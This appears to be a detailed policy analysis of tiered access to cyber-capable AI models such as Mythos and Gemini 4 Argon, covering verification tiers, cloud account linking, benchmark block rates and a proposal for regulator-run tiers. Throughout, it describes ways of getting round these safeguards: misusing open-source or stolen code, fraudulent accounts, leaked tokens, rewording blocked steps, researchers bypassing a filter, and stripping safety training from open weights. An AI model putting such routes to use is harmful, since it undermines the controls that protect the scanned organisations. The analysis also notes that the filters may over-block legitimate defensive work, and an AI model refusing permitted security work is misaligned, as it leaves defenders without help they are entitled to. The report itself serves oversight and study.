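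Data Ingenious also belongs to the Claude Partner Network, Anthropic's scheme for companies that build and sell services with Claude. IT Voice reported that the company had passed a rigorous evaluation to join and would build Claude into XgenPlus and other products. But the network has its own contract, the *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, and membership is not evidence that a company has a tier in the cyber program. A customer who sees "Anthropic partner" and "Mythos" in the same advertisement could easily assume that it is.

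An XgenPlus customer therefore cannot tell from public information whether Mythos had examined the software, would examine it later, or was processing any of the customer's own data. Anthropic would know which services it had approved, but it does not publish a list of them.

### Whether a vulnerability report helps an attacker

A report on a security flaw contains much of what an attacker wants to know. In mid-October, Claude Security's reports included "Reproduction steps", an ordered list of steps for triggering the flaw. By the end of the month, Anthropic had replaced this section with "How the attack works", which explains how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw. Another section covers the exploit scenario and the conditions it needs to succeed. Programmers need this information to judge how urgent a repair is.

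Even a patch reveals where the mistake was, through the lines it changes. An alert that someone is attacking a company's network reveals much less. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for products that detect attacks than for products that find flaws.

The report does not include a working exploit, and this omission gives more protection when the exploit is harder to write. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.8 rarely exploited the flaws that Mythos 5 usually could. For flaws like those, someone with a report and a weaker model would still lack the exploit, which is the hardest part.

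For others, the report may be nearly enough. When Anthropic defended Fable against the June export order, it argued that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could write the exploit in question. That argument weakens the case for Claude Security, since it implies an attacker who knows about a flaw may not need Mythos to exploit it. In April, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) warned that AI was changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. SecurityWeek wrote of exploits arriving within minutes.

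Still, an attack is harder with the product than with direct access to Mythos. A user with direct access can have Mythos find a flaw, write the exploit and correct it when it fails. A Claude Security user gets help only with the first step and needs another tool or a skilled person for the rest. That supports Anthropic's claim that limiting outputs reduces the risk, but the August announcement doesn't quantify the reduction. A study could measure it by giving some testers only the reports and others direct access, then comparing how many working exploits each group produces.

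An honest customer's reports can also reach the wrong people. Claude Security can automatically send new findings to other systems, such as the messaging service Slack, where more employees may see them. It also issues access tokens that let a program read every finding the token's owner can see. Anyone who stole a token would get a list of flaws that the company had not yet fixed. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* raised a similar concern that Glasswing might create a large database of vulnerabilities that would itself become a target.

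### Whose code the product scans

The harm a report can do depends mostly on whose software it describes. A company can use a report on its own software to repair a flaw, but a rival or criminal with a copy of the same code could use it to attack.

Claude Security's terms allow customers to scan only code that they or their company owns and has the rights to scan. The rules for an early version, on Anthropic's *Join the waitlist* page, made an exception for open-source projects that the company maintained or actively contributed to. The October terms dropped that exception and allow open-source code only if it is part of the company's own codebase.

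The technical checks show that someone controls a repository, but not that they own the software in it. For code on GitHub, the most widely used site for storing code, an owner of the organisation's account installs Anthropic's app and chooses which repositories it may read. Anthropic also checks each user's own GitHub account. These steps stop someone from scanning a company's private repositories without permission. But anyone can copy an open-source project into their own repository, and a thief can do the same with stolen code.

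Until mid-October, customers could scan only repositories on GitHub's own site or on company servers running GitHub's software. By the end of the month, they could also connect repositories on other servers by providing the repository's address and an access token. A token proves that its holder can read the code, which is weaker evidence of ownership than an administrator's consent.

Anthropic could look for scans of well-known public software, but ordinary companies would set off many false alarms, because most commercial programs contain open-source parts that the terms allow customers to scan. A company that scans a popular encryption library it uses could find a flaw that affects every other user. Reporting the flaw to the library's maintainers would benefit everyone, but a malicious company could use it to attack thousands of others without having broken the rule on whose code it may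 scan.

The Enterprise plan makes fraud somewhat harder, because the customer has a contract and a billing record and pays for the tokens each scan uses. A fraudster would have to set up a convincing company, though people had already created thousands of fraudulent Claude accounts by February. Scans also cost eligible organisations less in late 2026, when they automatically received up to $25,000 a month in Claude Security credits for two months.

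### Who audits the product maker

When another firm builds the product, Anthropic has to trust that the product's limits work. The firm could accidentally let customers send their own instructions or see more of the model's answer than intended. It could also add a text box in an update months after Anthropic approved the product, making a constrained product unconstrained. The published rules require approval for each new product but do not specify which changes to an existing one need another review.

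Anthropic's main safeguard is to check both the product and the firm that makes it. The firm must first join the verification program, then disclose how the product works and have an officer sign off. In August, Anthropic wrote that it and its partners had "abuse prevention measures" to verify that the model stayed within its intended scope, but it did not describe them. Retained data lets someone look later for requests that don't fit the product's purpose.

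A review that takes about a week probably depends a good deal on the maker's own description of the product. Anthropic may use the links to try the product, but the published list of what to prepare does not include an outside security test. The list covers who the product's users are, but not how closely the maker must check them.

Outside testers have mostly examined the models themselves. According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR examined the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release. These tests do not show whether a particular product keeps its customers from steering the model, because that depends on the maker's interface, its instructions to the model and its control of the output. To find out, an auditor would have to pose as a customer and attack each product.

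Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it sells Claude Security while deciding which other security products, some of which would compete with its own, may use Mythos. An independent auditor could apply the same tests to Claude Security and competing products.

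## Applying from a cloud account, October to December 2026

Before October 2026, Anthropic ran two schemes for security teams. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to organisations Anthropic had chosen. The Cyber Verification Program took applications, but it offered only Opus and Sonnet models, with fewer cyber blocks and the same level of access for everyone. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes the earlier program as free and meant for professionals whose legitimate work the blocks interrupted. On October 6, Anthropic merged the two schemes under the name Cyber Verification Program. Security teams could then apply for Mythos, including from an account with a cloud provider.

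Anthropic pointed to Glasswing's results. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 had so far been rated critical or high. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times greater. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) noted that the figures come from a survey with 33 reports, in which partners sorted their findings in different ways. The total is probably a fair minimum for what partners found, but fewer than half of them said how many flaws they had patched.

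### What each tier allows and requires

All approved applicants can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Their access tier determines which cyber requests the models will answer, while safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay the same. Anthropic prohibits some activities at every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. The table gives the rules as of December 2. A red team is a group that attacks systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is a login that needs more than a password.

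| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Also authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks and writing exploits | Also authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations whose testers do mainly offensive work | Organisations authorised to test critical systems |
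| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | MFA, and API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant MFA, seven-day keys, company accounts and devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | The same as Red Team, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews were taking longer | None |

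Defense Access requires the least evidence. An organisation verifies its business, describes its security work, confirms that it has the required controls and accepts the terms. In late October Anthropic aimed to decide within seven business days, and by December it was promising decisions in two days. A review that short can establish that a company exists, but probably not much about what its security team does. Payment companies like those that asked to join Glasswing in April could now at least apply without an invitation.

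The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A company with its own red team must show that it takes security seriously, for example with a current certificate from an outside security audit or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. It must name the team and its leader, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. It also needs proof of the team's skill, which can be professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report.

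A firm that tests other companies' systems needs one recognised credential in its own name. This can be a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without any of these can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, describes its services publicly, employs at least two certified testers and has recent client work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with the issuer, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

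Most of this evidence would be hard for an impostor to produce in a few weeks. The CVE credit is the weakest item because it proves only ability, and a skilled attacker can earn one by reporting a flaw. But Anthropic says that meeting a row of its list doesn't guarantee approval.

Some grounds for refusal are unrelated to certificates. In late October, Anthropic said it considered an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could divert the model's capabilities or compel the organisation to give access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, since a government can order even an honest company to give access. But an applicant can't do much about them, and a refused company may not learn whether the problem was its evidence or its country.

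A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, whereas OpenAI in August allowed no second attempt after a failed verification. This helps honest applicants who sent the wrong document, but it also gives impostors another try. An organisation that seeks a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one can use the lower tier while Anthropic finishes the review.

### The government's part in the top tier

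Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for Specialized Access in depth. The applicant must show it has authority to test the kind of system in question, and must describe the work it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic says that running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation, and that Defense Access suits most operators.

Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. Many of them would probably not qualify as new applicants. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to fix Firefox, and a company applying for that purpose in October would more likely have got Defense Access. The least restricted tier therefore contains organisations that Anthropic chose in the spring because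 their code was important, along with any it has since admitted because they had authority to test critical systems.

Anthropic has described the review only as a collaboration, so it is unclear whether officials can veto an applicant or merely advise. Anthropic said in October that it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, both American and foreign.

### From a Google project to an approved customer

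Suppose a payment company uses Claude through Google's Agent Platform and wants Red Team Access for its eight testers. An administrator creates an Anthropic account, which is free and needs no billing details. She uses an email address at the company's domain, because she can't change the address later.

She enters the ID of the Google project the testers work in on Anthropic's Verification Portal, which shows her a command to run in that project. Anyone might know the project's ID, but only someone with the right administrative permissions can run the command successfully. Once she confirms that she has run it and Anthropic verifies the result, the project becomes a linked account.

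The procedure on the other platforms differs only in detail. An AWS customer enters a 12-digit account number and creates a "verification role", an identity that the portal sets up inside the AWS account. A Microsoft customer must already have a Claude model running in Foundry. It then enters the IDs of its Azure subscription and company directory and runs a set of commands. A customer can link up to ten AWS accounts or Google projects to one Anthropic organisation.

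The administrator then opens the application. She completes the business and identity checks, adds the evidence for Red Team Access, confirms the security controls, accepts the terms and submits the application. She can't edit it after submitting.

If Anthropic approves the company, the tier takes effect in the Google project only once she turns it on there. She also accepts an "Advanced AI Safety Addendum" in Google's model catalogue and allows Google to share the testers' data with Anthropic. Mythos becomes available about five business days after the approval. If the company has a spending commitment with Anthropic, she must also complete a short form and accept an offer in Google's marketplace. The company's other Google projects keep the ordinary safeguards unless she links them too, which she can do without a new application.

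This gives Anthropic a direct relationship with a customer it might otherwise not know about. Anthropic knows the company's legal identity, has its agreement to the program's terms, and can link both to a particular account on Google's cloud. Google serves the model but doesn't have to judge whether the company is fit to use it. In June, companies that wanted Mythos 5 had no public list of the evidence they needed.

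Proof of control shows only that the applicant can administer the project, which an outside IT contractor may also be able to do. Anthropic relies on the business check to connect the project to the company, and on the company to know who else has administrative rights.

Customers of some products built on Claude, such as coding tools, can get approval in a similar way if the product's maker supports the program. The customer asks the maker for an enrolment link, opens it and connects its profile in the product to an Anthropic account. It can then apply for Defense or Red Team Access. This process identifies the customer to Anthropic. The approval belongs to the customer and is separate from the one a maker needs to serve its own customers with a restricted model.

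### What the customer still has to check

Anthropic asks the payment company for the name of its testing team, the leader's name and the approximate headcount, but not for an ID from each tester. The company picks the testers, runs the background checks and confirms to Anthropic that it has done so. Its administrator can add users later. For the two higher tiers, Anthropic says that added users must belong to the team named in the application and meet the security requirements.

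Anthropic can enforce the limit on users in its own Console, the service through which customers manage direct API access. The Console shows how many places an organisation has used, counting each administrator as one. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the program's access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic describes no such counter for linked cloud accounts, where the platform's permission system determines who can send requests, so Anthropic may have to trust the customer to stay within the limit.

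The limits matter because even careful employers sometimes hire the wrong person. Suppose again that one employee in 10,000 would misuse the model. A Red Team group that uses all 75 places has less than a 1% chance of including such a person. If a large company gave Defense Access to 5,000 developers and security staff, the chance would be about 39%. Groups of that size are possible because Anthropic recommends Defense Access for developers who do security-related work. It is therefore important that Defense Access doesn't allow much.

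Limiting the number of users does less to limit how much each one can do. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), one analyst at Booz Allen, an American contractor in Glasswing, used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems across 138 code repositories in twelve days. The company said this would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. A dishonest analyst with the same access could also review a lot of code.

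### API keys after December 15

Anthropic gave Defense Access customers until December 15 to strengthen their logins. Until then, any form of multi-factor authentication (MFA) was enough, and they could use API keys that expired within seven days. After that date, they would need phishing-resistant MFA and could no longer use static or long-lived keys.

Programs would instead log in through Workload Identity Federation. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains that the customer's program first gets a signed token from an identity system the customer already runs, such as AWS's or Microsoft's. The program presents this token to Anthropic, which checks it against rules the customer has set and returns its own access token, tied to one service account in the customer's organisation. The access token expires within minutes. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload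 Identity Federation* (2026) adds that developers using this method never have to handle a static key.

Under the old rule, somebody who found a leaked API key could have up to seven days to use it, while a leaked access token would be useless almost immediately. Like OpenAI's hardware keys, the new method does little against a dishonest employee or somebody who takes over the machine that runs the program, since that machine can request another token.

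Anthropic's instructions for the two higher tiers conflict slightly. Applicants must confirm that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but the Console's setup steps require them to turn keys off. A Console workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's rules, so the stricter requirement applies there. On Bedrock or Foundry, the platform controls the login methods. Customers could confirm to Anthropic that long-lived keys are off, but Anthropic presumably can't check this as easily as in its own Console.

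### The tiers in a test of Opus 5.5

Anthropic used CyScenarioBench to test how much the tiers restrict an attack. The benchmark has 10 challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation under realistic constraints. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each challenge five times under the safeguards for each setting, for a total of 50 trials per setting.

| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
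|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The model succeeded 67.6% of the time without any safeguards. ETV Bharat gives this figure as the result for Specialized Access. Fifty trials can't produce 67.6%, so the figure must come from a different number of trials or another way of scoring. It is almost the same as the 68% under Red Team Access.

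The difference between Defense and Red Team Access is very unlikely to be due to chance. An attacker whom Anthropic wrongly approved for Defense Access would rarely get the model to complete an operation like these, but one wrongly approved for Red Team Access would get nearly everything the model can do on them. This justifies asking a red team for certificates and test reports when a defensive team only has to describe its work. OpenAI found a similar gap in August between its two Daybreak tiers, though it used different requests and a different model for each tier.

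The 8% success rate for Defense Access is less certain. Even if all 50 trials were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 19%. The trials may not have been independent, because all four successes could be attempts at one easy challenge. A trial that the filter stopped "at some point" may also have given the user something useful before the block. The results don't show how well the filter would work against a person who rewords each blocked step.

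The test doesn't distinguish Red Team from Specialized Access. Help Net Security reports that the filters for Red Team Access still block some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. The filters blocked nothing in 50 trials, so the challenges probably included no such actions. To measure what Specialized Access adds, Anthropic would need challenges that involve something like a power grid.

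Anthropic took the results as reason to be confident that it could safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. That conclusion also needs evidence about the applicants, which a model benchmark can't provide. Nobody in the test pretended to be a security firm or bought a year-old company to meet the registration rule. A separate test could send invented applicants through the Verification Portal and count how many are approved for each tier. Anthropic could also report how many approved organisations it later removed for misuse.

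The benchmark also doesn't test requests from honest users. A malware analyst with Defense Access needs the model to answer questions about real attacks, and Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still have permitted work refused or blocked. A filter that stopped 46 of 50 attacks could also be stopping a lot of defensive work, and measuring how much would require a second set of purely defensive tasks.

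### Mythos in AWS GovCloud

On November 30, Anthropic opened the program to American public-sector security teams, who could use Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 through Amazon Bedrock in AWS GovCloud (US), a separate part of AWS for government work. GovCloud was the first region where approved customers could use Mythos for work subject to ITAR, the American rules on arms exports. AWS's Alex Martinez said US citizens operated the infrastructure.

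Two days later, Anthropic's help page still limited the program on Bedrock to organisations exempt from data retention. Anthropic doesn't require human review of these organisations' flagged prompts. The simplest way to reconcile the two is to assume that public-sector customers in GovCloud have this exemption. It would suit them because ITAR restricts foreign nationals' access to military technical data, so an agency could hardly let just any reviewer read its prompts. Alternatively, Anthropic and AWS may have made a special arrangement for GovCloud that the help page didn't cover.

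If the agencies have exemptions, Anthropic relies mostly on its approval of each agency and on the agency's control of its staff. A government employer may control its staff well, since agencies that handle military secrets already vet their employees, probably more thoroughly than a private company doing its own background checks. But agencies also use contractors, and the outsiders who reportedly used Mythos Preview in April got in through one of Anthropic's contractors.

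The opening shows that Anthropic was cautious about military and intelligence customers but never banned them. In October, Anthropic said it was cautious because such customers might repurpose the model or pass it on. An agency seeking to repair its own systems poses less of that risk than a contractor building tools for several agencies, but both might describe their work as cyber defence.

### Gemini 4 Argon, where Google is both developer and platform

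Google faced a simpler version of the problem with its own model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on September 30 for coding, office work and cyber defence. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that security teams got it first. They received it through the Fairwind Program, which Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes as a scheme for a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security partners.

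BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google said releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach" and that it would use the first testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards. The company was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for early access to powerful models. Google said Argon had already found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide.

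The restriction on the whole model lasted about two weeks. In mid-October, Google released Argon to developers and businesses worldwide. At the same time, it said it would open Fairwind to hundreds more partners and give them a version without the cyber guardrails, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. Google then had the same arrangement as Anthropic, with a filtered model on general sale and a less filtered one for vetted customers.

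A Google Cloud customer can use Argon without linking an account to a second company. Google already has the customer's contract and billing record, runs the model and receives the prompts. It can therefore compare what the customer said in its application with what the customer does, without asking another company for data. It can also suspend both the customer's access to the model and its cloud account.

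This removes the gap between developer and platform but not the one between the customer and its users. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets organisations, limits access to approved teams and forbids partners to resell or share it. Google must still trust partners to follow these rules, because if one shared its access with a client, Google would see the requests but might not be able to tell that they came from outside the approved team.

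Google has also been less open about how it chooses customers than Anthropic, whose applicants can read in advance which certificates count. Google published no selection criteria when it held back an earlier security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* mentions "due diligence checks" to limit the program's use to defence and research.

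Involving two companies can also have advantages. In June, Amazon's researchers found a way past part of the filter on Fable, which Amazon was hosting, and their findings reached the government. A cloud company that hosts someone else's model has its own reputation to protect and less reason than the developer to overlook a fault. When Google hosts its own model, outside testers or another part of Google have to provide that check.

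### A proposal for tiers set by public bodies

Companies that sell the models set up all these tiers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulating bodies run a tier system instead. National AI safety institutes would run it within their own countries, and an international standards body would publish the criteria, the evidence required for each tier and the conditions of access.

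Their first tier, AI for Learning, is for students, teachers and the general public. Its systems are deliberately limited in ability, and anyone can use them anonymously or download them. The second, AI for Exploration, is for research and business. Users have to register, and the identity checks and monitoring become stricter as the systems become more capable. The third contains systems at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations can use them, and there is a record of who used each system and a way to withdraw access.

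A system is scored on four scales: what it can do, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences are in its field, and a combination of its declared use and proven safety. Its tier is the highest that any of the four indicates. For example, a system of medium ability that works for long periods with authority over outside actions could belong in the third tier because of its independence alone. A developer can't get a powerful system into a lower tier by declaring an educational purpose.

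Toh and Jain would assign whole systems to tiers, while Anthropic's tiers sort customers of the same models. The difference matters for a model like Fable, which shares its weights with Mythos but is on general sale because of its filter. Under the proposal, proven safety could affect the conditions of access within a tier, but apparently could not move a frontier system to a lower one. Read literally, this rule would limit Fable to vetted organisations, and a retailer that wanted help with its sales figures would have to use a weaker model or apply for access. A regulator could avoid this by assessing Fable and Mythos as separate systems, but it would then have to decide how reliable a filter must be before it counts as a limit on ability.

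Toh and Jain's strongest argument is for having an independent body make the decision. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, it would have no sales to lose by refusing an applicant, and its single set of criteria would spare a security firm from proving itself separately to each developer. The US government's role in Specialized Access is a small step in this direction, but it covers only one tier at one company, and neither the government nor the company has published criteria for it. Toh and Jain concede that statutory thresholds are slow and coarse, which is a real difficulty in a field where Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November.

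Both systems depend on the model staying on somebody's servers. Toh and Jain cite research in which people removed the safety training from a published model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, with less than $200 of computing. Partly for this reason, they would not allow public downloads of anything in the third tier. An international body could impose that rule only on countries that accepted it.
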